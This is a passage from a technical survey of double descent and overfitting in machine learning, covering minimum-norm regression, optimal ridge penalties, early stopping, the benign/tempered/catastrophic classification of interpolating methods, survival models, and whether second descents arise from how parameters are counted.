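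Nakkiran uses $d=1{,}000$ independent normal features (his $d$ is the $p$ of the earlier formulas), true parameters with $\|\beta\|=1$ and label noise with $\sigma=0.1$. The learner takes the minimum-norm solution. Read with $d$ fixed and $n$ growing, the exact solution for isotropic features gives an excess error, meaning the error beyond the unavoidable $\sigma^2$, of about

$$\begin{cases}\|\beta\|^2\Big(1-\dfrac nd\Big)+\sigma^2\dfrac{n}{d-n} & n<d,\\[2ex] \sigma^2\dfrac{d}{n-d} & n>d.\end{cases}$$

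| Training examples, $n$ | Bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Bias falls as examples are added and reaches zero at the threshold, because each new example reveals a part of $\beta$ that the earlier ones did not. Variance rises until the threshold, as the smallest singular value shrinks, and then falls.

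These columns are calculated with the training inputs held fixed. Nakkiran defines variance to include some of the missed signal, and his figure falls from 0.26 at 500 examples to 0.18 at 900 before rising sharply. The total agreed closely with his simulations, which averaged over 50 training sets at each size.

The minimum before the peak lies at $n=d(1-\sigma/\|\beta\|)$, which is 900 here. The error then grows more than fivefold by 990 examples, and doesn't fall back below its value at 900 until about 1,053. Discarding 90 of 990 examples would therefore reduce the error. Cleaner labels narrow the peak but don't remove it. With $\sigma=0.01$, the minimum moves to 990 examples. If $\sigma$ is at least as large as $\|\beta\|$, there is no first descent, and every example added up to the threshold raises the error.

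Nakkiran notes that bias can also rise when the model's form does not match that of the true function, as in Mei and Montanari's random-feature model. He calls it "extremely unsatisfying" that the most popular way of training models can get worse with more data.

### From a limit to a proof

The formula is exact only in the limit of large $n$ and $d$. The claim that more data hurts compares two training sets of different sizes at the same finite $d$, so it also needs a bound on how far the error from a single training set can be from the limit. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (Li, Xie and Wang, 2020) addresses this by proving that, for isotropic features and fixed true parameters, the error of an overparameterised fit is approximately normally distributed around the limit, with a spread that shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. The proof requires the features to be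 independent with a finite fourth moment, but not to be normal.

With 100 features, they drew the 95% band for the error at every training-set size from 1 to 200. For some pairs of sizes below 100, the whole band for the larger training set lies above the whole band for the smaller one. In Nakkiran's case, their formula gives a range of roughly 0.16 to 0.22 with 900 examples and 0.8 to 1.4 with 990, so the rise is not caused by a few terrible training sets skewing the average. In simulations with 1.5 features per example and 150 to 450 features, between 93.8% and 94.7% of errors fell inside the nominal 95% band.

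More training data can also raise the error in classification. In *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification*, the learner sees only some of the available features and fits labels of +1 and −1 by least squares. As the number of examples approaches the number of features seen, the share of new examples it misclassifies approaches one half, the same as random guessing. The paper compares training sets with one fifth, two fifths and three fifths as many examples as there are available features. For a learner that sees about half of the features, the smallest training set gives the lowest error and the largest gives the highest. The largest set has more examples than the learner has features, but the two numbers are still close enough that the error remains near its peak.

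### Translation, images and other cases

Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers of many sizes on 4,000 and on 18,000 examples of German–English translation. Test loss was generally lower with 18,000 examples, but it peaked at a larger model size. At some sizes between the two peaks, models trained on 4.5 times as much data had higher test loss. They then varied only the number of examples for two Transformers, and in both, test loss rose as examples were added over part of the range.

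The experiment measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the correct next piece of text. Perplexity can rise because a model is confidently wrong more often, without making many more mistakes, so the experiment does not show how much worse the translations became. The training sets were also small subsets of a collection of 160,000 sentence pairs.

The image results are milder. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with added label noise. Doubling the data brought no improvement over one range of widths, and even quadrupling it brought none over another. Small and very large networks did gain from the extra examples. Near the threshold, the two effects of extra data roughly cancelled, producing a plateau. The clearest peak came from a model that is linear in its parameters, with 1,000 random Fourier features.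 When it was trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, its test error peaked at 1,000 examples.

*Implicit Bias and Invariance* (2025) is a study of how Hopfield networks, which store patterns as stable states, learn whole families of graphs from samples. One experiment used cliques, groups of vertices that all connect to one another, in graphs of 32 vertices. For cliques of 8 and of 12 vertices, the test error fell, rose for a while and then fell to zero as the number of training cliques grew. The rise was more pronounced when the cliques were small.

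The error can peak more than once as training examples are added. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) cites work from 2020 that found two peaks, one due to label noise and one due to the nonlinearity of the features. It adds that, in linear random-feature models with exact labels, several descents can arise just because the training data come from sources whose features have different correlations. This matters for the advice to collect more data, since larger datasets often mix sources.

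### Ridge regression and the best penalty

Ridge regression gives up the exact fit in exchange for smaller parameters. It chooses the $w$ that minimises

$$\|Xw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the answer approaches the minimum-norm solution. In a direction with singular value $s$, the minimum-norm solution divides the noise by $s$, while ridge regression multiplies it by $s/(s^2+\lambda)$, which can never exceed $1/(2\sqrt\lambda)$.

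With 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, the smallest singular value is typically around 0.03, so the minimum-norm solution multiplies the noise in that direction by about 30. Ridge regression with $\lambda=10$ multiplies the noise by at most 0.16 in any direction. It also shrinks the signal, multiplying it by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$ in a direction with singular value $s$, but where $s^2$ is 1,000 the signal shrinks by only 1%.

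In 2020 Nakkiran, Venkat, Kakade and Ma proved that tuning the penalty $\lambda$ removes the peak in some linear models. With isotropic normal features and the best $\lambda$, the expected test error never rises as the number of examples grows. They proved a similar result for growing model size, also for isotropic data. The best $\lambda$ is $d\sigma^2/\|\beta\|^2$, which is 10 in Nakkiran's example.

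A Bayesian argument explains both the value and the result. Suppose each true parameter is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\|\beta\|^2/d$. The ridge estimate with $\lambda$ equal to the noise variance divided by this prior variance is then the posterior mean. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) notes that no other estimator has a lower expected squared error in that setting. Another example cannot raise the expected error of an optimal estimator, because one could always ignore the example. Isotropic normal inputs have the same distribution in every direction, so the expected error of ridge regression depends only on the length of $\beta$, and the conclusion also holds for any fixed $\beta$ of that length.

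The following excess errors come from the large-$d$ formulas for Nakkiran's example:

| Training examples, $n$ | No penalty | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=10$ (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.155 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.090 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.059 |

The error of 0.095 at the old peak agrees with a relation in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015). When the true parameters are drawn at random, the penalty is optimal and there are as many examples as features, the squared error in the parameters times the error on new noisy labels equals $\sigma^2\|\beta\|^2$. Here the two errors are 0.095 and 0.105, and their product is about 0.01.

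The middle column shows that a penalty can be too weak to stop more data from raising the error. With $\lambda=0.1$ the peak is finite, but going from 900 to 1,000 examples still more than doubles the error. A penalty can also be too strong. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, the error at 1,000 examples is about 0.45, nearly all of it lost signal. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) compares the best penalty with a fixed one, both for ridge regression and for the lasso, which penalises the sum of the parameters' absolute values. In both methods, the error with the best penalty falls steadily as the number of examples per feature grows, while the error with a fixed penalty may not.

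In practice nobody knows $\sigma$ and $\|\beta\|$, so people choose $\lambda$ by trying several values on held-out data. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, showed both in theory and in practice that test error can fall, rise and fall again as the penalty varies, so a search that stops at the first minimum may settle on the wrong penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise when they varied weight decay, the version of the ridge penalty that people use for neural networks. They also list a peak in both model size and training time for five-layer networks trained with weight decay. This fits the middle column of the table, although there is no simple formula for the best amount of weight decay in a network. The 2020 paper on optimal ridge regression reported experiments in which well-tuned penalties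 mitigated double descent in neural networks, but its theorems don't cover neural networks.

### Correlated features and averages over subsets

The Bayesian argument for ridge regression fails when features are correlated. It assumes the true parameters have no preferred direction, but the error then depends on whether $\beta$ lies along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Nakkiran's group left the general case as a conjecture, which Patil and Du (2023) settled in the limit of large $n$ and $d$ in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*.

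As a different remedy, they considered drawing many random subsets of the training data, computing the minimum-norm solution on each and averaging the results. They proved that averaging over all subsets of a given size is equivalent, in the limit, to ridge regression on the full data with a penalty that grows as the subset size shrinks.

For isotropic features, their equations are easy to solve. In Nakkiran's setting with 1,000 training examples, the best penalty, 10, corresponds to subsets of about 905 examples. A single minimum-norm fit to 905 examples avoids the peak and has an error of 0.19, while a fit to all 1,000 is useless. Averaging the fits to all subsets of 905 halves the error to 0.095.

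The equivalence gives an indirect proof of the conjecture. For a fixed subset size, the error of the average can only fall as the full training set grows, so the error at the best subset size falls too. The best average matches the best ridge regression, so the error of ridge regression with its best penalty also falls. A direct proof is hard because there is generally no closed formula for that error.

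Patil and Du allow labels that depend on the features in a nonlinear way, and features that are correlated mixtures of independent numbers. They assume that signal and noise strength stay the same as the ratio of features to examples changes. Their result describes a limit, so it does not rule out a small rise in error from one particular $n$ to the next, whereas the isotropic theorem covers each added example. On three image datasets, CIFAR-10, MNIST and USPS, they found that averages of 100 fits closely matched ridge regression with the predicted penalty. This supports the equivalence on real data, but the experiments did not test whether error falls steadily with more examples.

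A well-tuned ridge penalty prevents extra data from raising the error, but outside the isotropic case it may not give the lowest possible error. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* compares ridge regression with every method that rescales each direction of the data by a continuous function of its strength. Ridge regression can be the best of these even for correlated features, provided that each level of variance holds a share of the signal proportional to its number of directions. Otherwise, no choice of $\lambda$ attains the lowest possible error.

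For deep networks, the vote among five ResNet18s probably overstates how much averaging helps, because Nakkiran and colleagues drew new wrong labels for each network. The five networks therefore memorised different mistakes, which a vote can cancel. Someone with one noisy dataset would train every network on the same wrong labels. The other test, with five-layer networks and no added noise, does not have this problem.

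### Early stopping

Stopping gradient descent early has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty, because gradient descent is slow to fit directions with small singular values. When the singular value $s$ is small, $t$ steps of size $\eta$ from zero cover a fraction of about $\eta t s^2$ of the distance to an exact fit. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ covers about $s^2/\lambda$, so the two match when $\lambda=1/(\eta t)$.

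In Nakkiran's example at $n=d$, a step size of 0.00025 makes 400 steps comparable to the best penalty of 10. Both methods then fit a direction almost fully where $s^2$ is 1,000, but only about 9% where $s^2$ is 1. The direction with $s$ near 0.03, which causes the worst of the peak, would need about four million steps, so a run that stops near step 400 barely fits it.

A network whose training stops before it fits the training data never reaches the threshold in effective model complexity. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of their peaks vanish if each network's training stops when its test error is lowest. With this optimal stopping, the larger training set was always better for the Transformers that had got worse with 4.5 times the data. The team had seen no case in which extra data hurt an optimally stopped network, but knew of no reason why one could not exist.

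*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) goes further and argues that one should no longer expect double descent under ordinary practice, including early stopping. The evidence supports this for sample-wise non-monotonicity, but there is at least one exception for model size. ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 without added label noise still had a peak in test error when Nakkiran and colleagues stopped every network at its best epoch.

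## Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting, from 2019

The double-descent curves for model size, data and training time show test error only at finite sizes, so they leave open how much an exact fit to noisy labels raises test error as the number of training examples, $n$, grows without limit. A model with a fixed number of parameters eventually has too many noisy examples to interpolate, so studying this limit requires a model that grows with the data or has infinitely many parameters from the start, as kernel machines do. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) accordingly treats benign overfitting as a property of a sequence of learning problems, in which the number of features, their correlations and the noise level may all change with $n$.

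The exact solution for minimum-norm regression already shows that, with isotropic features and two features per example, noise in the training labels adds about $\sigma^2$ to the test error. This holds for a hundred examples or a million, so more data at this ratio does not make the noise harmless.

### Hiding noise in weak directions

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when that cost shrinks to zero. They also studied the minimum-norm solution, but allowed the inputs to vary more in some directions than in others. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, strongest first. Two effective ranks measure how many directions remain after the $k$ strongest:

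$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If $m$ directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal $m$. Unequal variances make both ranks smaller, and $r_k$ is never larger than $R_k$.

The error bound splits the directions into strong and weak ones. The number of strong directions, $k^*$, is the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. Suppose the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$ and $k^*$ is less than a certain fraction of $n$. Then for large enough $n$, the excess error is with high probability at most

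$$C\left[\|\beta\|^2\lambda_1\max\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{r_0}{n}},\,\tfrac{r_0}{n}\Big)+\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big)\right],$$

where $\beta$ holds the true parameters and $C$ is a constant. The noise term is essentially exact, because the expected excess error is also at least a constant times $\sigma^2(k^*/n+n/R_{k^*})$. If $k^*$ exceeds the allowed fraction of $n$, the excess error is at least a constant times $\sigma^2$.

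A small case with 100 training examples shows how weak directions absorb noise. The inputs have variance 1 in one strong direction, which determines the labels apart from noise, and variance 0.0001 in each of 10,000 weak directions. The weak part of each example has a squared length of about 1, and the weak parts of different examples are nearly perpendicular. The minimum-norm solution can therefore absorb the error in one label by adding a multiple of that example's weak part to the parameters, which barely changes the predictions for the other examples. A new example's weak part is also nearly perpendicular to those of the training examples. Its inner product with each has a mean square of 0.0001, so the 100 absorbed errors together add only about $0.01\sigma^2$ to the test error.

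Estimating the strong direction adds another $0.01\sigma^2$, as it would in ordinary least squares on that direction alone. In the bound, the weak directions contribute $n/R_{k^*}$ and the strong direction contributes $k^*/n$, with $k^*=1$ and $R_1=10{,}000$. If only 200 weak directions shared the same total variance, the weak parts would overlap much more and the noise would add about $\sigma^2$.

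The $r_0/n$ term accounts for lost signal. The weak directions act on the strong one like a ridge penalty equal to their total variance. Here that total is 1, and the fit loses about 1% of the signal. If each weak direction had variance 0.01 instead, the total would be 100 and the fit would lose half. This is why overfitting is not benign with isotropic features. Diluting the noise requires many more than $n$ features, but $r_0$ equals the number of features in this case and must be much smaller than $n$ to preserve the signal.

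Overfitting is therefore benign if $r_0/n$, $k^*/n$ and $n/R_{k^*}$ all tend to zero. Few sequences of variances meet these conditions when there are infinitely many directions and the variances stay the same as $n$ grows. For variances of the form $k^{-s}\ln^{-t}(k+1)$, Bartlett and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign only if $s=1$ and $t>1$, where the variances fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite. The conditions are much easier to meet if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than $n$. The variances of the original inputs may then fall exponentially, as long as every direction also has a little extra variance. The total of this extra variance must grow more slowly than $n$ without being exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues consider this the more typical way for benign overfitting to arise.

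Their proof assumes that the inputs are linear mixtures of independent random numbers. This assumption fails even for very wide networks that stay almost linear in their weights, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. The distribution of the data can also affect benign overfitting more than it affects the location of the double-descent peak. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that when the learner minimises the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares, whether benign overfitting occurs can depend strongly on whether the data are normally distributed.

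### Three possible limits

In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argued that many interpolating methods used in practice are not benign, and that non-benign overfitting takes two very different forms, tempered and catastrophic. They classified a learning procedure by the limit of its expected test error as $n\to\infty$. In the table, $R^*$ is the lowest error any predictor could achieve, and $K$ is the number of equally common classes.

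| Class | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | $R^*$ | $R^*$ |
| Tempered | above $R^*$ but finite | between $R^*$ and $1-1/K$ |
| Catastrophic | infinite | $1-1/K$, the error of random guessing |

The classes cover every procedure whose error has a limit, including procedures that do not interpolate, so the tempered class is very broad. It includes a regression method whose error settles at a thousand times the noise variance and a binary classifier that is wrong 49% of the time.

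One-nearest-neighbour classification is a simple tempered method. It gives a new input the label of the closest training example, so it interpolates by construction. Suppose that the input fully determines the true class, except that a random 10% of labels, in training and test data alike, are flipped. As training examples fill the space, the nearest one almost always has the same true class as the new input. The prediction then disagrees with the test label when exactly one of the two labels is wrong, which has probability

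$$2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18.$$

The best possible error is 0.10. Shalizi recalls in *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* that, under some smoothness assumptions, this method's limiting error is at most twice the best possible.

A majority vote among the three nearest neighbours misidentifies the true class with probability 0.028, which lowers the error on noisy labels to about 0.12. The overfitting is still tempered, as it is for any fixed number of neighbours. If the number of neighbours grows like $\log n$, the error tends to 0.10, but a vote among several neighbours no longer reproduces every training label.

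*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) restates the classes in terms of information. Every interpolating method has to store the noise in its training labels, which is about 0.47 bits per example when labels are flipped with probability 0.1. A benign method stores all of this noise but expresses none of it in predictions for new inputs, while a tempered method expresses a fixed fraction of it. The paper's catastrophic class differs slightly from that of Mallinar and colleagues because it includes any method whose average prediction stays wrong on some share of inputs, even if the method does far better than guessing.

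### Kernels and the decay of their eigenvalues

Kernel regression can fall into any of the classes. It amounts to linear regression on features derived from the kernel, usually infinitely many, and the kernel's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the variances of those features. Mallinar and colleagues derived the limiting test error, including the unavoidable $\sigma^2$, for kernel regression without a ridge penalty:

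| Eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ | Limiting error | Class |
|---|---|---|
| $i^{-1}\log^{-\alpha}i$, with $\alpha>1$ | $\sigma^2$ | benign |
| $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha>1$ | $\alpha\sigma^2$ | tempered |
| $i^{-\log i}$, or a steeper fall | infinite | catastrophic |

Any fixed positive ridge penalty lowers the error to $\sigma^2$, but the model then no longer fits the training data exactly. The benign case is the same narrow one that Bartlett's group found.

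The calculation gives each feature a score $L_i$ between 0 and 1 for how fully the fit learns it from $n$ examples. Without a penalty the scores add up to $n$. For large $n$ the test error is approximately

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}.$$

If the eigenvalues fall steeply, there are too few weak features to spread the noise across. About $n$ features have scores near 1 and the rest have scores near 0, so the sum of squares is close to $n$ and the error becomes very large. If the fit instead uses $2n$ features with scores of ½, the sum of squares is $n/2$ and the error is $2\sigma^2$. With $10n$ features and scores of 0.1, the error is only $1.11\sigma^2$.

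The eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel, $e^{-\|x-z\|/w}$, fall roughly as $i^{-(d+1)/d}$ for inputs of dimension $d$. Its overfitting is therefore tempered, with an excess error that shrinks roughly as $1/d$. The kernels of very wide ReLU networks in the almost-linear regime have eigenvalues that fall at the same rate when the inputs lie on a sphere. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall much faster, so its overfitting is catastrophic.

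That seems to conflict with the 2019 digit experiment, in which a Gaussian kernel machine was more accurate than every finite random-feature model. The number of dimensions probably explains the difference. In simulations with inputs on a sphere and labels of pure noise, Mallinar and colleagues saw the Gaussian kernel's error start to diverge, but this took more examples in higher dimensions. On a 1,000-dimensional sphere it had not happened even with a million examples. The digit images have 784 pixels each, and the training set has only 60,000 images. A method's class can therefore be a poor guide to its error on a dataset of realistic size.

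The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, mainly replacing the kernel's features with independent normal variables. Simulations support it. With eigenvalues set to follow $i^{-\alpha}$ exactly, the measured error at 1,024 examples was close to $\alpha\sigma^2$.

Mallinar and colleagues knew of no standard kernel whose eigenvalues fall slowly enough for benign overfitting in a fixed dimension, but they constructed an artificial one by adding a constant to a kernel only where its two inputs are identical. This change turns ridge regression into an exact fit. Predictions for new inputs stay the same, but the function jumps to the noisy label at each training input. Benign overfitting in low dimensions needs spikes of roughly this kind, and the large networks that Gamba's group examined did not have them.

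### Noise profiles of neural networks

To classify neural networks, Mallinar and colleagues used noise profiles. A noise profile is the limiting test error as a function of the amount of noise $\sigma$ in the training labels:

$$P(\sigma)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb E\big[\text{test error after training on } n \text{ examples with noise } \sigma\big].$$

They estimated it by plotting the error for increasingly large training sets and seeing where the curves settled. For classifiers they measured error on clean test labels, so a benign method's profile stays at the best possible error for every moderate noise level.

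Wide ResNets, which have more filters per layer than ordinary ResNets, had tempered profiles when trained to interpolation on CIFAR-10, both with all ten classes and with just two, animals and vehicles. More data lowered the error only to a level that rose with the label noise. The same happened on a task with almost nothing to learn, in which three-layer networks were trained on points on a sphere in ten dimensions, all of one class apart from a few flipped labels. Networks that fitted the flipped labels still misclassified some new points, even with hundreds of thousands of training examples.

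The classification profiles approached straight lines with a slope of about one, so when 10% of the training labels were wrong, the network misclassified roughly 10% of new inputs. One-nearest-neighbour gives the same result because it copies a wrong label 10% of the time. This resemblance does not show that networks work like nearest-neighbour methods, and Mallinar and colleagues regarded the slope as unexplained.

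Early stopping changed the class of overfitting. On pictures of house numbers showing 0 or 1, Wide ResNets stopped at the best epoch approached zero error as the training set grew, even with many flipped labels. In a regression experiment, a small network got close to the best possible error early in training. Its test error rose once its training error fell below the noise variance, because from then on it could reduce training error only by fitting noise.

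A network of fixed size cannot interpolate an unlimited number of noisy labels, so the profiles in these experiments extrapolate from moderate training sets that the network could still fit. The results are good evidence that interpolating networks of this kind generalise worse when trained on noisy labels at ordinary sizes, but weaker evidence about what happens if networks and datasets keep growing together.

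### Catastrophic overfitting and the interpolation peak

Mallinar and colleagues list regression at the double-descent peak as catastrophic. Its error diverges if the number of features equals the number of examples at every sample size $n$. But the peak appears when models of different sizes are compared on a fixed amount of data, whereas "catastrophic" describes how a single procedure behaves as the amount of data grows.

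A model can be close to the peak without overfitting catastrophically. With isotropic features and 1.1 features per example, noise adds $10\sigma^2$ to the error, an amount that does not grow with $n$, so the overfitting is tempered. Catastrophic overfitting can also occur far from any threshold. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, far more than an exact fit needs, and its error still diverges in a fixed dimension. A second descent does not make overfitting benign either. In isotropic regression, error falls beyond the peak, but at any fixed ratio of features to examples it tends to a level above the best possible error.

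Catastrophic overfitting can also have causes other than label noise. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) analyses data with one unusually strong direction as the number of features per example grows. If the true parameters have a component along that direction, the bias can diverge while the other parts of the error stay bounded.

### Simplicity, dimension and smoothness

Tempered overfitting in deep networks was at first only an experimental finding. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, proved it for networks whose weights are 0 or 1. The proof covers both the smallest network that fits the noisy training set and a network chosen at random from all weight settings that fit it. When labels are flipped independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the error is close to $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, the same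 as for one-nearest-neighbour. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 0.18.

The proof depends on how many weights a network needs to memorise wrong labels. Fitting $N$ labels, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them wrong, takes roughly $H(\varepsilon)N$ weights beyond those needed for the true rule, where $H$ is the binary entropy. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ that is 0.47 weights per example, about the minimum that could encode the mistakes. There are few possible networks that small, which limits how badly one that fits the data can do on new inputs.

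This result matters for the idea that a preference for simplicity explains why large models generalise. Harel and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Manoj and Srebro that even the shortest computer program that fits a noisy dataset overfits in a tempered way. A preference for simplicity can therefore prevent catastrophic overfitting, but the noise still does some harm. Harel and colleagues' theorem does not cover networks trained by gradient descent, and it requires a training set that is large compared with the square of the input dimension but much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

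The input dimension can affect whether a network's overfitting is tempered or benign. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 result by Kornowski's group on two-layer networks that learn a constant from partly flipped labels. Overfitting was tempered in one dimension, but benign when the dimension was at least of order $n^2\log n$ for $n$ training examples. For 1,000 examples that is about 7 million dimensions, so most real datasets are far from meeting this condition.

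Another 2023 result in their summary shows that the type of overfitting can depend on how one measures error. For minimum-norm two-layer networks with one input variable, overfitting was tempered when measured by absolute error but catastrophic when measured by squared error. A few very large mistakes can make the average squared error infinite while the average absolute error stays finite.

Karhadkar and colleagues studied functions that fit noisy data exactly while staying nearly as smooth as possible. They measured smoothness by a Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives. They proved that, in a fixed dimension and for a limited range of these norms, the excess error of every such function stays above a positive constant no matter how many examples there are.

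The reason is that each of the $n$ examples has a surrounding region that takes up about $1/n$ of the space. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label has to stay near that label over a fixed share of the region. Since a fixed fraction of the examples have noisy labels, the affected areas together cover a substantial part of the space, however large $n$ is.

This qualifies the small-norm explanation of double descent. The 2019 theorem by Belkin's group showed that smooth exact fits predict well when the labels contain no error. With noisy labels in a fixed dimension, smoothness can rule out the narrow spikes that would limit the errors from fitting noise to small regions. Karhadkar and colleagues' bound gets weaker for functions with larger norms, so it allows a rougher fit to do better. It also doesn't establish whether the overfitting is tempered or catastrophic. Karhadkar and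 colleagues cite work showing that, for kernel methods, a suitable kernel width can still make interpolation approach the best possible error.

In some tasks, labels that look like noise are worth remembering. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) mixes examples that follow a rule with arbitrary facts that a model can only memorise. Kernel regression with a small ridge penalty recalled the facts with little error and still predicted new examples of the rule well, so the spare capacity was useful in itself.

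### Survival models

Survival analysis predicts the time until an event such as death or relapse, often for people whose records end before the event occurs. Liu, Cai and Li (2025), in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, tested four neural networks for this task and concluded that overfitting in them "should not be regarded as benign".

Nobody can observe the risk that these networks estimate, so there is no label to match exactly. Liu and colleagues instead define interpolation as reaching the lowest possible training loss. They prove that none of the four can do this with finite weights. DeepSurv, for example, gives each person a risk score, and its loss depends on the differences between scores. Getting within $\epsilon$ of zero loss requires gaps between scores of about $\log(1/\epsilon)$, which grow without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

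They simulated 3,500 people, about 55% of whom had incomplete records, and trained networks of increasing width without regularisation. Two of the models, PC-Hazard and DeepSurv, treat time as continuous. PC-Hazard's test loss fell, rose and clearly fell again, but it settled above its first minimum. DeepSurv had a much weaker second descent. The other two models, Nnet-Survival and N-MTLR, divide time into intervals, and their test loss rose steeply in very large networks.

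The true risk function has a loss of about 6.65 on the training data, but the training loss of the largest DeepSurv networks fell towards zero. Once it dropped below the true function's loss, the predicted scores quickly became too extreme.

The lack of a finite exact fit cannot be the whole explanation, because PC-Hazard lacks one too and still has a clear second descent. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly and evenly each loss flattens near its minimum. They also use "benign" more loosely than Mallinar and colleagues do. Liu and colleagues compared large and small models trained on the same amount of simulated data, so their experiment supports caution about very large survival networks but does not establish which of Mallinar and colleagues' three classes those networks belong to.

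### Catastrophic overfitting in adversarial training

Researchers who study adversarial attacks use "catastrophic overfitting" for something else. An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that a network misclassifies it. Adversarial training applies such changes to the training images to make the network robust. The cheapest version computes each change in a single step, moving every pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

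$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}\big).$$

In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter described how adversarial training with a single-step attack can suddenly fail. Within about an epoch, the model's accuracy against stronger attacks, which take several smaller steps, can drop to nearly zero. Its accuracy against the single-step attack stays high, so someone who monitors only that attack will miss the failure.

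Here the network has overfitted to one method of attack. This can happen with correct labels and a fixed training set, and the network may still classify unaltered images well. By contrast, a classifier that overfits catastrophically in Mallinar and colleagues' sense does no better than guessing on ordinary test data.

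## Whether the second descent comes from how parameters are counted, from 2023

Plots of model-wise double descent show test error against model size, which is nearly always measured by the number of parameters. In 2023 Curth and colleagues argued that measuring size this way produces the second descent in the non-deep models of Belkin's 2019 paper. In their view, each of those plots joins two ways of adding parameters, and test error follows an ordinary U-shaped or falling curve for each way taken separately.

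### Leaves, trees and boosting rounds

The argument is simplest for decision trees. Belkin's group added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added more trees and averaged them. Curth and colleagues repeated this on 10,000 digits, but also varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. When they fixed the number of trees and added leaves, test error either fell or fell and then rose. Adding trees with the number of leaves fixed always reduced it. The double-descent curve appears when an experimenter first adds as many leaves as possible and then starts adding trees.

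That turn does not have to occur at the interpolation threshold. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by starting to add trees at 50, 100 or 200 leaves per tree. They found the same result for boosting, where they varied the number of boosting rounds instead of leaves and the number of boosted models instead of trees.

### Linear regression as a fit in n directions

Belkin's group changed only the number of random features in the regression experiment, so a second axis is harder to find there. Curth and colleagues find it in the minimum-norm solution. With more features than examples, that solution is a weighted sum of the $n$ training inputs, so it can vary in only $n$ directions. In the earlier example of $x_1+x_2=2$, the solution (1, 1) has two parameters, but finding it amounts to fitting one number, the distance along the diagonal.

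They prove that the minimum-norm fit gives the same predictions as a two-step procedure, which finds $n$ perpendicular directions from the inputs alone and then fits one parameter per direction by least squares. Features beyond the $n$th therefore only improve the directions and add no fitted parameters.

To separate the two effects, Curth and colleagues fitted the labels on a chosen number of principal components, the directions in which the features vary most across the training set. Test error followed a U-shaped curve as they added components with the surplus of features fixed, and it fell as they increased the surplus with the number of components fixed. Alternating between the two produced several peaks, and the curve last turned at 15,000 features for 10,000 examples. A second descent could also occur in models that never interpolate the training data.

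This agrees with the exact theory about the mechanism. Curth and colleagues show that surplus features make the matrix of components better conditioned, so its smallest singular value is no longer tiny compared with the largest. Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024), in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, found that for data with a few dominant directions, regression on principal components prevents the interpolation peak because choosing components acts as regularisation.

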